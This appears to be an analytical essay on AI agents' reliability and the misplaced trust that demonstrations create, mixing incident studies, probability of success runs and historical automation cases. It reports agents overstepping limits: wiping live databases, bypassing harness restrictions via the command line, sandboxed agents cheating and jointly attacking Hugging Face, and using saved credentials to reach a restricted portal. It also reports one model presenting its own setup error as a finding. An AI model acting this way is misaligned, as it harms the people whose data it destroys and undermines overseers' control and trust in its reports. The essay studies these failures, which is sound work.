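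Wang and colleagues also tested causes directly by rebuilding 96 of the incidents offline. For the Replit case, they built an application with a fault to repair and a set of tests that wipes whatever database it runs on. The tests used the live database in one version and a temporary one in the other. Current models wiped the live records in about half of the sessions with the live database and in none of the 15 sessions with the temporary one. Across the 48 rebuilds without an attacker, five models caused the reported harm in 20% to 31% of sessions, compared with at most 1% after the researchers removed the hazard.

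This is the best evidence for the engineers' view, because changing the agent's surroundings prevented nearly all the harm with every model. But part of the contrast is built in, since the researchers designed the safe versions so that even a deliberately reckless agent could not do the damage. The result confirms that removing a hazard works, but it does not show that the hazard was the only cause. Agents facing the same hazards avoided the harm in most sessions. Warnings that named the hazard and its consequence after each tool output also reduced harm for all five models, to 2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, without reducing their access.

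The third collection concerns files on developers' own computers. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) analyzed 290 public reports from February 2024 to March 2026, most of them from GitHub. They classified 158 as incidents with confirmed harm and the rest as demonstrated attacks or weaknesses. They labeled 100 reports by hand, had an agent label all 290, and reviewed its output.

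Zhong and colleagues found that the model contributed to 168 of the 290 cases. It took an action that did not match the user's intent in 130 and failed to follow instructions in 56, while malicious instructions played a part in only 21. One agent made a mistake that many people could have made when it tried to delete a file named "~" and erased the user's home directory, which the command line represents with that symbol.

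The harness, the program that carries out the model's commands and is supposed to restrain it, contributed to 218 cases. In 77, agents got around a restriction on the harness's own tools by using the command line, where the restriction did not apply. These counts overlap. They also include attacks and weaknesses, many of which are inherently harness flaws, so the harness may contribute to a smaller share of accidents alone. Still, the counts support the engineers' suspicion that many limits on agents are weaker than they look. Agents on a developer's machine normally run with all of that developer's privileges, and blocking only some of the ways to reach a file leaves the others open.

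None of the collections can say how often agents fail, because nobody knows how many agents were running without incident.

### The laboratories' own agents

Of the 199 incidents that Wang and colleagues studied, 30 happened in the evaluation environments of AI vendors, and in 21 of these the main cause was an agent going beyond its task. This counts against the view that demonstrations are the main cause of misplaced trust, because vendors' staff make the demonstrations and see the failed attempts, so they should be the hardest to fool.

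In July 2026, OpenAI ran cybersecurity evaluations with tens of thousands of agents, each in a sandbox, an environment that was supposed to be isolated. Some agents had impossible tasks and, while looking for a way to cheat through OpenAI's internal package repository, came across agents in other sandboxes. One agent opened a message board that about 1,200 agents used, and 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. No person directed the attack, and Hugging Face reported that the agents had reached internal datasets and service credentials.

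Another OpenAI agent accessed Australian government health portals, including one for Medicare statistics, and the government opened an investigation in September 2026. When Wang and colleagues rebuilt this incident, the models used a sign-in saved in the browser to enter the restricted part of the portal in 14 of 15 sessions, but in none of the 30 sessions without the hazard. The agent in the rebuilt version had inherited its access, much as the retailer's agent would if it ran under a senior developer's account.

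OpenAI did not need a sales demonstration to persuade it to run its own agents. The permissions view fits these cases better, since the agents could access both the shared repository and the saved sign-in. But customers seldom give agents impossible tasks in security tests, so the cases mainly show that agents can exceed their bounds even when no demonstration has impressed anyone. Demonstrations could still contribute to failures in other cases.

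Wang and colleagues also rebuilt the first step of the Hugging Face incident with 70 agents, half of which lacked a key they needed. When a configuration file listed a message board, 11 of the 35 agents without a key posted requests on it. When the file listed a read-only copy instead, none of the 70 posted, although the board was still running. The agents had the same access in both cases, so changing the file was enough to change their behavior. In a variant that forbade agents to message other workers, 39 of 50 agents without a key posted anyway. Lemkin's instructions in capital letters and Crane's project rules had also failed. Removing the shared service seems more reliable than telling agents not to use it.

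### Why nobody narrowed the access

Tighter access would probably have prevented the losses at Replit and PocketOS and, by Amazon's account, the AWS outage. This is a strong argument for least privilege, which works even if managers keep misjudging demonstrations. But although broad access made the damage possible, that doesn't explain why the access was so broad.

Part of the explanation is that people did not know how much access the agents had. Lemkin thought his live data was separate, Crane thought his token was for domains, and Amazon described its engineer's permissions as broader than expected. In the first two cases, the power to delete a database came from a product's design or a token's default scope, and nobody had weighed the evidence about the agent before it got that power.

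Users also remove restrictions for convenience. Zhong and colleagues describe sandboxes that blocked test suites and software builds. Some harnesses offer to rerun the failed command outside the sandbox, and after enough of these offers, users turn the sandbox off. Restricting an agent interrupts an organization's work every day, but may prevent only a single disaster.

Least privilege also doesn't determine which task an agent should be given, only what access that task needs. If the retailer wants page layouts repaired, the order database is off limits. But if the tax repair impresses the managers so much that they ask the agent to fix any fault it finds overnight, some of those faults will be in the order database, and the rule will let the agent change it. A demonstration can therefore widen an agent's access without anyone breaking the rule, by persuading people to give it a larger job.

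Some jobs require dangerous access. An agent that makes payments, for example, must be able to move money. One of the incidents that Wang and colleagues rebuilt was a mistaken transfer of $441,000 from a cryptocurrency wallet. None of the five current models repeated that mistake, but an older and much smaller one did, so a more capable model seems to have removed a failure that least privilege alone would have left possible. Engineers can reply that a payment agent should have a spending limit, and that destructive actions should be reversible whatever the task. Railway's 48-hour delay, for example, protects customers even from a program that is authorized to delete their data.

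Lemkin's case comes closest to showing that a demonstration influenced what an agent was allowed to do. He built a prototype in a few hours, was delighted with it, and immediately started a project that would hold real data. But he had tried the product himself rather than watched a seller present it, and he noted its limits in the same post. His enthusiasm helps explain why he gave the agent a serious job, though it doesn't explain the agent's access to the live database, which Replit gave to its customers' agents regardless of what had impressed them. Crane relied on a model's reputation and a vendor's documentation, and the public accounts of the Kiro outage describe no demonstration.

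None of these records shows a seller's or a colleague's demonstration leading to the access that did the damage. That is weaker evidence against the demonstration view than it may seem, because people who write up incidents rarely ask why the organization adopted the agent. Wang and colleagues labeled each incident on six points, including its setting, its cause and the type of harm, but not the reason for adoption, so their counts would be the same even if half of their 199 incidents had begun with an impressive demonstration. To find out, an investigator would have to ask who chose the agent, what they had seen it do by then, and whether anyone had looked at its credentials before it started work.

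## How much a successful demonstration can prove about reliability

The managers had seen the retailer's agent complete one repair by the time it got credentials for the live shop. A single success is some evidence of reliability. Simple probability shows roughly how much evidence it is, and how much more testing the managers would have needed before letting the agent work unsupervised.

### What a run of successes rules out

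Suppose the agent fails each task with probability p, independently of its other results. It then completes n tasks in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. A long run without failures is unlikely if p is high, so an observer who sees one can rule out high failure rates. Statisticians often rule out any rate that would produce such a run less than 5% of the time. The highest remaining rate, called the 95% upper bound, is the solution to (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which is p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n). For large n this is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

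| Successes in a row, no failures | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Approximation 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | too rough to use |
| 10 | 26% | 30% |
| 20 | 14% | 15% |
| 100 | 3% | 3% |
| 300 | 1% | 1% |

An agent that fails 95% of its tasks still has a 5% chance of passing a one-task demonstration, so a single success rules out only extremely high failure rates. Even ten successes in a row could come from an agent that fails a quarter of its tasks overall.

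The upper bound is a cautious figure rather than a best guess. Someone who initially considered every failure rate equally likely would, after ten successes, put the chance of failure on the next task at 1/12, or about 8%. Someone who had good test results from a similar shop could reasonably put it lower. But the managers need the upper bound because they need to know how bad the agent could be.

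### How choosing the best take changes the result

These bounds assume that the audience sees every attempt. Suppose instead that an agent succeeds 30% of the time, and a presenter records eight attempts and shows only the best one. The presenter has a 94% chance (1 − 0.7⁸) of recording at least one success, even though the agent usually fails.

Researchers who test agents measure both pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^k, the probability that all k succeed. A company that lets an agent act unsupervised needs a high pass^k, but a presenter with time to retry can produce a successful demonstration with only a high pass@k.

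| Success rate on each attempt | pass@8 | pass^8 |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 94% | 0.007% |
| 90% | over 99.99% | 43% |
| 99% | over 99.99% | 92% |

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) found in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that the agents they tested often failed to repeat a success on the same task.

How much the managers should learn from a success depends on how many attempts were made to get it. Suppose they think the agent is equally likely to have a success rate of 30% or 90%. If they watch it attempt one task live and succeed, the probability that its rate is 90% rises to 75%, because an agent with that rate is three times as likely to succeed. If they see only the best of eight recordings, the probability rises to just 51%, because an agent with either rate would very likely succeed at least once in eight attempts.

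A live demonstration can prove much more if the audience picks the tasks. An agent with a 30% success rate would complete all ten tasks about six times in a million, so ten live successes practically rule out such a low success rate. An agent that fails 1% of the time would complete all ten with 90% probability, and one that fails 5% of the time would do so with 60% probability. Ten successes therefore do little to distinguish these two agents, though the difference between them may matter most for unsupervised work on a live shop.

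### Errors too rare to appear

Some failures are so rare that an honest demonstration will almost never include one. Suppose the retailer also has an agent that updates customers' orders, and that once in every 5,000 tasks, on average, it deletes records it should have kept. The probability that a 20-task demonstration contains no such error is 0.9998²⁰, or 99.6%, so even an attentive audience would almost certainly not see one.

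In live use, the agent handles 200 tasks a day, or 18,000 in 90 days. The probability that it wipes records at least once in that time is 1 − 0.9998¹⁸⁰⁰⁰, or about 97%. By the eighteenth day, it is more likely than not to have done so. This agent would normally be expected to give a flawless demonstration and then wipe records within three months, even though nobody at the demonstration was unlucky or careless.

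The retailer would need to run a pilot of about 15,000 tasks, or 75 days at 200 tasks a day, to have a 95% chance of seeing the error once.

### When the evidence is good enough

Managers can compare the benefit of an unsupervised agent with the losses it might cause. Let u be the upper bound on the agent's failure rate, L the loss from one failure, and B the benefit per task of letting it act without approval. A cautious rule is to grant autonomy only if u × L is less than B. After n tasks without a failure, u is about 3/n, so the agent needs more than 3L/B successes in a row to meet this rule.

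If autonomy is worth $20 a task and a failure costs $500,000, the agent needs about 75,000 successes to justify autonomy. At 200 tasks a day, that takes just over a year. If backups cut the loss to $500, it needs only 75, which takes less than half a day. The evidence required falls in proportion to the loss, which supports the engineers who would rather limit the damage an agent can do than study how often it errs.

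The rule also shows why 20 successes might justify letting an agent sort email but not issue refunds. After 20 successes, the failure rate could still be as high as 14%. If sorting an email automatically saves ten seconds and a mistake wastes a minute, the expected loss at that rate is about eight seconds, so it is reasonable to let the agent sort email. If an unsupervised refund saves $3 of staff time and a mistaken one costs $100, the expected loss is about $14, which is more than the saving. The agent would need about 100 successes before issuing refunds on its own.

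The same rule can show that a company has waited too long. If the retailer's developers have carefully read 600 layout repairs and found no fault, the failure rate is probably below 0.5%. A bad layout costs $500 in lost orders, so an unchecked repair would lose the retailer at most about $2.50 on average. That is the cost of two minutes of a developer's time at $75 an hour. If reading a repair takes longer than that, the retailer should let the agent make layout changes without approval.

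B, the benefit of autonomy, should include only what the company gains by removing the approval step. An agent whose repairs save $20 each may still save $18 per repair when a developer approves them. B is then $2, and with a $500,000 loss the agent would need 750,000 successes. A company that counts everything the agent saves as a benefit of autonomy will grant autonomy too early.

The rule has a margin of safety because it uses the upper bound on the failure rate instead of the best guess. After a long run of successes, the best guess is about 1/n, and using it would reduce the requirement from 75,000 successes to 25,000. A single failure during testing raises the upper bound to about 4.7/n and the requirement to almost 119,000 tasks. Under the rule, a loss is also bearable if it is rare enough. A small company that would go bankrupt if it lost one database should be stricter, since it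 could not recover the loss from later savings.

### What the calculation assumes

The calculation depends most on whether the test tasks resemble the real ones. Suppose 2% of the faults in the live shop are of a kind that never appears in the tests, and the agent always gets them wrong. It could pass a million tests and still fail on 2% of its work. The tasks in a demonstration are especially likely to be unrepresentative, because the presenter chooses them.

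The runs must also be independent, and repeated attempts at one task are not. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, for example, an agent using OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of the software tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Suppose the agent succeeded half the time on the tasks with mixed results. Its overall success rate would then be 50%, but its results would be distributed very differently from coin tosses. Eight tosses of a fair coin would include at least one head 99.6% of the time and would all be heads 0.4% of the time. Eight attempts at a randomly chosen task would include at least one success about 66% of the time and would all succeed about 33% of the time. A presenter who ran a task from the first group 300 times would get 300 successes,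 which would prove the agent reliable at that task but reveal nothing about the others. The retailer therefore needs to test the agent on many different faults, preferably drawn at random from its own records.

The calculation also assumes that somebody notices every failure and that the agent stays the same. A new model, a reworded instruction or a new tool can change the failure rate, so the upper limit calculated from earlier successes may no longer hold.

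### Reliability across repeated runs

Rabanser and colleagues measured how agents behave when they repeat a task or face changed conditions. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that require web browsing, file handling and multi-step reasoning. In τ-bench, which simulates customer service, the agent talks to customers and changes bookings or issues refunds. The researchers used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because earlier work had found errors in the other 24. Each agent attempted each task five times.

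To score consistency, they calculated p̂, the share of the five attempts that succeeded, for each task. The task's score is (2p̂ − 1)², and the agent's score is the average over all tasks. A task on which the agent succeeds five times out of five scores 1. Four successes score 0.36 and three score 0.04. An agent that fails all five times also scores 1, because the measure concerns repeatability rather than ability. (Five attempts are few for this purpose. An agent that succeeded at random half the time would score 0.2 on average, although in the long run it should score zero.)

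The measure of overall reliability combined consistency with robustness and predictability. Robustness is how well the agent performs when instructions are reworded, tools fail or data formats change. Predictability is how well its stated confidence matches its results. Across models released over 24 months, overall reliability improved only slightly, with moderate gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model can approach a task in more ways and doesn't always use the same one.

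Most models coped well with failing tools but varied widely in how they handled rewording. In the paper's invented example, an agent might book the right flight for "Friday morning" and the wrong one for "Friday AM". Unlike a presenter, who can rehearse a wording that works, the retailer's staff and customers will use whatever words occur to them.

Recent models were noticeably better calibrated, meaning that when they reported 80% confidence, they were closer to being right 80% of the time. But even perfect calibration doesn't always show which answers to check, since an agent that is right 70% of the time can achieve it by reporting 70% confidence on every answer. On τ-bench, models generally got better at giving wrong answers lower confidence than right ones. On GAIA, they did not improve noticeably, and some of the newest models got worse.

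Recent models also broke the rules of the customer-service tasks much less often, and the most capable model from each company did best. Wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation, while severe violations were rare. However, the test was too small to show that severe violations are rare enough for unsupervised work. Even if a model committed none in its 130 attempts on τ-bench, the upper bound on its rate of severe violations would be about 2.3%, and the true uncertainty is larger because the attempts cover only 26 tasks.

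The study has other limits. Its two benchmarks cover a small part of what agents do, and the researchers ran each with only one supporting program around the model. A language model judged the violations. Where they could, the researchers used settings that reduce randomness, so agents in ordinary use may be less consistent than these results suggest. The newest models they tested, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, are no longer the best available.

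Agents can fail much less often even though reliability has barely improved, because Rabanser and colleagues designed their reliability measures to be independent of how often an agent succeeds. If a retailer replaced a model that fails on 20% of tasks with one that fails on 5%, it would have a quarter as many failures, even if it could predict the remaining ones no better than before. This would be a large improvement for a company that applies the decision rule.

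Rabanser and colleagues agree that a model capable enough never to fail would also be reliable, but they consider current models far from that point on realistic tasks. Until then, they argue, two agents with the same success rate can carry very different risks. An owner can keep an agent away from the kind of task it always fails at, but not if it fails on different tasks each time. They conclude that an agent that unpredictably fails on 10% of its tasks may be a useful assistant when a person checks its work, but is unacceptable when nobody does.

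### What current models can do

The best models of late 2026 are much stronger than those Rabanser and colleagues tested, but they still fall short on much ordinary work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports the October 2026 results of hand-graded tests based on Epoch AI's own work, such as designing graphics and planning research. The top models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met an average of 65% of the requirements for employees. In Hong's November results, GPT-6.2 Astra also averaged 65%, while Claude Fable 5.2 reached 82%.

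A score of 65% does not mean that the model completed 65% of the tasks. Hong and colleagues write that Epoch would have rejected or revised every one of those results if an employee had submitted it. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was evaluating too small a token budget, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models. Someone who read only the finished report might have been impressed, because the mistake was in the setup.

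A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human would take, that METR predicts the model will complete half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the best public models have horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder software tasks with checkable answers. In March 2025 the figure was about an hour, and it now doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

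Requiring a higher success rate shortens the horizon considerably. When METR tested GPT-5 in August 2025, the model's 50% horizon was 2 hours and 17 minutes, but its 80% horizon was 25 minutes (tdo, 2025, *tdko's Shortform*). METR derives these figures from a logistic curve that relates success to the logarithm of task length. Extending that curve to a 99% success rate would give GPT-5 a horizon of about 30 seconds. This illustrates how steeply the horizon falls, but it isn't a measurement. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

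The curve may also have the wrong shape. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalyzed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Between about two and thirty minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for the models. If that also holds for the retailer's repairs, limiting the agent to five-minute faults instead of twenty-minute ones would barely improve its reliability.

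The exact time horizons are also uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that plausible errors in the human task times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but changed the doubling time by less than 10%.

Real work seems to be harder for agents than these tests. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes how the company's researchers use coding agents. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents finished 46% of the two-to-four-hour research tasks that staff delegated to them. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a trained model. An honest demonstration of a training-run check at OpenAI could therefore lead an audience to greatly overestimate how well the same agents would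 handle inference code.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares 80% horizons based on benchmarks with those that OpenAI and Google found in their own work. The benchmark horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam estimated the benchmark horizons from the models' scores on other tests, so the exact ratios are doubtful. But even a gap a tenth as large would be a serious problem for a manager who assumed that test tasks resemble real ones.

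A model's results also depend on its setup. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a model can work out the rules of unfamiliar interactive environments. In November 2026, ARC Prize, the foundation behind the test, verified a score of 100% for GPT-6.2 Astra on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. On the standard setup, the same model scored 70.3%. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup. A buyer who compared Astra's adapted score with Fable's standard one would think Astra was well ahead, even though Astra scored lower than Fable when both used the standard setup.

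OpenAI used a similar adapter for the earlier GPT-6 Astra, which scored 99.9%. The software company MindStudio argues that the adapter may be fair if OpenAI's products also preserve a model's reasoning from one step to the next, as some do. But it says that comparing the score with those of models tested under less favorable conditions is misleading. The retailer has a similar problem if the head of engineering demonstrates an agent with hand-tuned instructions and the live shop runs it with the default ones.

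### What a single success does prove

A successful demonstration, if genuine, proves that an agent can do a task at least once, which can be important to know. If the managers had believed that no program could find and repair a tax fault, the four-minute demonstration would have proved them wrong, however many earlier attempts had failed.

In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026), Ethan Mollick, who writes about using AI, describes asking Claude Fable 5.2 for the most impressive thing it could create for readers. It produced a video with a twist ending. Mollick states that this took one attempt with no feedback, which makes the success more informative than the best of eight attempts would be. Mollick also finds that the model's remaining weaknesses are no longer simple errors, so they are harder to describe. That makes it harder for a company to know which tasks to test.

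Defenders of early adoption can also argue that cautious judgments about agents go out of date. On January 14, 2026, Ajeya Cotra predicted that the best 50% time horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year. By March, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Cotra wrote that the forecasts already felt much too conservative.

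Agents have improved similarly at paid work. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes the Remote Labor Index, which measures how often human judges consider an agent's work on a real freelance project at least as good as a professional's. In October 2025, the best agent met this standard on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2. A company that rejected agents after testing them in 2025 made a sound decision about those agents, but should not rely on those results today.

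Hong and colleagues dropped basic chart-making from their evaluation because Claude Fable 5.1 produces an acceptable chart on the first attempt most of the time, and Epoch now partly automates this work. That success rate is good enough for charts because somebody can see that one is bad and make another, but it would not be good enough for changes to the retailer's order database.

Better models should eventually make rare disasters rarer, but this could take a long time. If GPT-5's curve kept its shape as horizons doubled every 3.6 months, the odds of failing at a task of a given length would fall tenfold in about 15 months. Suppose an agent now causes a $500,000 loss once in 500 tasks. If autonomy is worth $20 a task, the rate would have to fall to one in 25,000 to break even, which would take about two years at that pace. This rough estimate assumes that destructive errors decline as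 fast as ordinary failures, which nobody has established. Backups that cut the loss to $500 would make the same agent worth using immediately, since its expected loss would be $1 a task.

Evidence in an agent's favor also goes out of date. If the retailer replaces the model behind its agent, the 600 faultless layout repairs become evidence about a model it no longer uses. The new model will probably be better on average, but it may fail at tasks the old one handled well. Collecting 75,000 successes takes more than a year at 200 tasks a day, and AI companies now release new models every few weeks or months. A retailer that keeps upgrading may therefore never have enough evidence about any one model to justify giving the agent autonomy that puts $500,000 at risk, unless it first reduces what a failure can cost.

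## What happened when earlier automation was adopted after a demonstration

Software agents are too recent for anyone to have followed many of them from a first demonstration through ten years of use, but older machines have longer histories. A translation program, a quiz-playing computer, a self-driving car, an elevator brake and a driverless taxi each had a famous demonstration. In each case the audience saw some things and missed others, but the cases differ more in how much money or authority the machine then received, who could have stopped it, and how things ended.

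### A translation program that knew 250 words

On January 7, 1954, a computer at IBM's New York headquarters translated Russian sentences into English for journalists. The operator who typed them in knew no Russian. One translation read, "We transmit thoughts by means of speech." The New York Times put the story on its front page, and Hutchins (2004), in *The Georgetown-IBM experiment demonstrated in January 1954*, calls it probably the most influential publicity machine translation has ever received.

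The program, a joint project of IBM and Georgetown University, had a vocabulary of 250 word stems and endings and applied six rules. Each entry had at most two English equivalents and code numbers that helped the program choose between them. The stem "ugl-", for example, could mean "angle" or "coal". Its code made the program check the ending that followed, and the code on that ending determined which meaning it used. Other rules reversed the order of two neighboring items or left one untranslated. None used anything beyond the items next to the one being translated.

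The presenters had chosen sentences that suited these rules. None of the sentences was a question, a negative or a compound, and nearly all the verbs were in the third person. Most were about organic chemistry and followed a few fixed patterns, so the program could have handled more of the same kind with a larger dictionary. About 20 others dealt with subjects such as law and military affairs. Hutchins concludes that the team had written dictionary entries and codes specifically for these sentences, and that nobody could have extended the program that way. Journalists mostly quoted this second group, which was weaker evidence of what the program could do in general.

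Nobody concealed how small the experiment was. Newspapers reported its 250-word vocabulary, and Leon Dostert, who led the Georgetown side, compared it to the Wright brothers' first flight at Kitty Hawk. He also predicted that machines might translate important kinds of text within five years, perhaps three. Hutchins found in *The first public demonstration of machine translation* that newspapers copied this forecast word for word from IBM's press release. IBM counted more than sixty sentences in the demonstration, but the press accounts together record only twelve.

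Dostert hoped the demonstration would attract research money, but Georgetown received no official support for almost two and a half years. Meanwhile, Soviet researchers read about the demonstration and built a similar system, and their interest seems to have prompted Georgetown's first grant, in June 1956. The demonstration therefore helped Georgetown get funding partly by prompting a rival to act, much as Abrahamson's theory of bandwagons would suggest. Once funded, the Georgetown researchers studied the 1954 coding for a few months and then abandoned it.

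By the mid-1960s, the US government had spent about $20 million on machine translation and related work, according to ALPAC (1966), a committee that advised the agencies funding it. By the committee's accounts, Georgetown received about $1.7 million, and the Air Force provided nearly half of the total. ALPAC concluded that there had been no machine translation of general scientific text without human help, and that none was likely soon. When Georgetown tried to produce useful translations in 1962, people had to correct them, which took slightly longer and cost more than translating by hand. In a test on physics papers, people who read uncorrected machine translations were 21% slower and had 29% lower comprehension than those who read human translations.

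ALPAC also printed some of the 1954 sentences after samples from four newer programs, and invited readers to notice that the old ones were easier to read. It called such early results "deceptively encouraging". Hutchins objects that the 1954 program was a showcase for a small set of sentences, so comparing it with systems built for any scientific text was invalid. He is right to defend the later systems this way, but ALPAC's point about the demonstration still holds, because the committee had itself noted that excellent output on selected text had no practical significance.

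Nelson (1967) wrote that the agencies funding machine translation had been losing faith and cutting funds for four or five years before ALPAC's report, which is often remembered as the end of funding. ALPAC's own figures only partly fit this account. Air Force spending fell from $1.5 million in 1959 to $561,000 in 1962, then jumped to $2 million in 1964.

This case is evidence that a demonstration can raise hopes and help bring in money even when everybody knows how limited it was, but not that it leads people to stop checking a machine's work. When the Air Force put machine translation into regular use, its staff corrected the output before readers received it. The mistakes mostly cost money, and ALPAC wondered why the Air Force was paying more for these translations than better and faster human ones would have cost.

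### From a quiz show to a cancer hospital

IBM had much less control over its next famous language demonstration. In February 2011 its Watson computer beat Ken Jennings and Brad Rutter, two champions of the television quiz *Jeopardy!*, in front of about 15 million viewers, according to IEEE Spectrum's *IBM’s Dr. Watson Will See You...Someday*. IBM did not write the clues and the champions were trying to win, so the match, like AlphaGo's, was good evidence of the ability it tested.

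Watson's quiz-show win was poor evidence of how it would perform in medicine. A quiz clue has one accepted answer, and everybody learns at once whether the machine got it right, whereas an oncologist works from incomplete records and may never find out whether another treatment would have been better. *What Ever Happened to IBM's Watson?* (Lohr, 2023) reports that Dr. Kohn, who worked for IBM, wanted to use Watson for a narrower question about a specific drug rather than to recommend cancer treatments. "I was told I didn't understand," Kohn said. Insiders told Lohr that most of IBM's top managers had come from services and sales, and that product experts might have recognized Watson as a powerful but limited machine built for a quiz show.

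In June 2012, the University of Texas MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston signed a contract with IBM that led to the Oncology Expert Advisor, a system meant to read patient records and medical literature and help doctors elsewhere match the center's standard of care. In October 2013, MD Anderson (2013) announced that it and IBM would show a prototype. Less than a month later, in *The future of cancer treatment and research* (2013), it told patients that its doctors would "soon" use the system, starting with leukemia.

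The system was never used to treat patients. CIO, drawing on a report by the university's auditors, says the project cost $62 million over more than four years and extended its IBM contract 12 times. The project began with one group of blood disorders, then added five types of leukemia after eight months and lung cancer two years later, each time before the previous version had helped to treat anyone.

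The auditors found that the project had avoided most of the checks on its spending. It did not go through the center's process for approving information technology. Ars Technica reports that most of the project's agreements involved no competitive bidding, that some fees were just below the amount that required approval from the university's governing board, and that the center paid invoices whether or not it had received the services.

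Lynda Chin, who led the project, replied that the technology rules did not apply because the project was research. According to The Cancer Letter's *Is it research or run-of-the-mill IT?* (2017), she told the auditors that the idea was too risky for ordinary research grants, so donors had to pay for it. The university's chancellor also thought the goals of such a project were bound to shift. This defense is reasonable for 2012 but harder to accept for November 2013, when the center was telling patients that doctors would soon use the system.

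The auditors explicitly gave no opinion on whether the Expert Advisor worked. Medical staff told them that the lung-cancer version had reached nearly 90% accuracy in an internal pilot. Becker's Hospital Review's *MD Anderson may sever IBM Watson partnership* reports that IBM defended the system by saying its recommendations agreed with experts 90% of the time and the center could probably have deployed it. But the center had changed its medical records software in 2016 and nobody had connected the Expert Advisor to the new system, so a good result on the old records was not enough to put it to use. Agreement with experts also does not show whether patients would have done better.

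IBM ended its support in September 2016, and both sides agreed that the system was not ready for patients. The university prohibited its use in treatment. The quiz victory may have helped Watson get funding, and the center's checks on spending failed, but its much stronger checks on treating patients held.

IBM also sold a separate product, Watson for Oncology, which it had trained with Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York. This one did reach hospitals, and by July 2018 IBM counted 230 of them and more than 84,000 patients, according to Fortune (2018). Documents obtained by the medical news site Stat described unsafe and incorrect recommendations and attributed them to training on hypothetical cases rather than real patients, according to the same article. The documents recorded no harm to patients, and IBM called the account inaccurate and out of date.

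*IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*, a Stat investigation republished by Scientific American, found that IBM had published no scientific papers on how the product affected doctors and patients, so hospitals had to judge it for themselves. By 2018, more than a dozen of IBM's partners and clients had stopped or reduced their Watson cancer projects, according to MM+M. Doctors still chose the treatments, so a hospital could drop the product without changing who made the decisions.

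### Tesla's 2016 video

In October 2016, Tesla released a video of a Model X driving itself through traffic and parking. It opened with the claim that the person in the driver's seat was there only for legal reasons. In July 2022, Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's director of Autopilot software, described under oath how the company had made the video. Reuters' *Tesla video promoting self-driving was staged, engineer testifies* reports that it showed abilities the system did not have, such as stopping at a red light and moving off at a green one.

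Viewers did not see that the car was following a predetermined route or that drivers took control during test runs (Boing Boing, 2023). Elluswamy also testified to a crash they did not see, in which a car hit a fence in Tesla's parking lot while the team was trying to show it parking with nobody inside.

Xural's *Tesla's 2016 video promoting self-driving technology was staged, company's engineer testifies* quotes Elluswamy explaining that the video was meant to show "what was possible to build into the system" rather than what customers could buy. Google's Oriol Vinyals later defended the Gemini video in almost the same way. But The Drive points out that the Tesla video's opening text was in the present tense. Tesla was also already selling cars with Autopilot, which steered and kept its distance from other traffic but needed an attentive driver.

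A Tesla owner could therefore give the car autonomy in practice just by looking away. Walter Huang, an Apple engineer, died in March 2018 when his Model X steered into a highway barrier in Mountain View, California. Elluswamy's testimony came from the lawsuit Huang's family brought. According to Fortune (2023), federal investigators said the car had not detected Huang's hands on the wheel at impact and that he might have been playing a game on his phone. The National Transportation Safety Board blamed Autopilot's limits, Huang's distraction and overreliance on the system, and Tesla's weak monitoring of drivers.

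According to the investigation, Huang had told his family that Autopilot had steered toward the same barrier before, yet he apparently still took his eyes off the road. Months of mostly uneventful commuting may explain this better than the video does. The name Autopilot and frequent praise for the system from Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, may also have influenced him, so nobody can isolate the video's effect.

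The first large verdict against Tesla over Autopilot came from a crash in Key Largo, Florida, in April 2019. George McGee had Autopilot on and was reaching for a dropped phone when his Model S ran through an intersection and hit a parked car. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing nearby, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. McGee testified that he had trusted the technology too much. Tesla argued that his foot was on the accelerator, which overrode the system's speed control, and that no car at the time could have prevented the crash. In August 2025, a federal jury assigned two-thirds of the blame to McGee and one-third to Tesla, and ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million, most of it in punitive damages. The trial judge refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026.

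Regulators had little power to stop any of this in advance, because American carmakers certify their own cars. In 2017, the Safety Board recommended that manufacturers prevent drivers from using such systems on roads they were not designed for. The Board can't enforce its recommendations, and Autopilot still worked on the road in Key Largo two years later. In December 2023, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which can order recalls, pressed Tesla into recalling about two million cars to strengthen the checks on drivers' attention.

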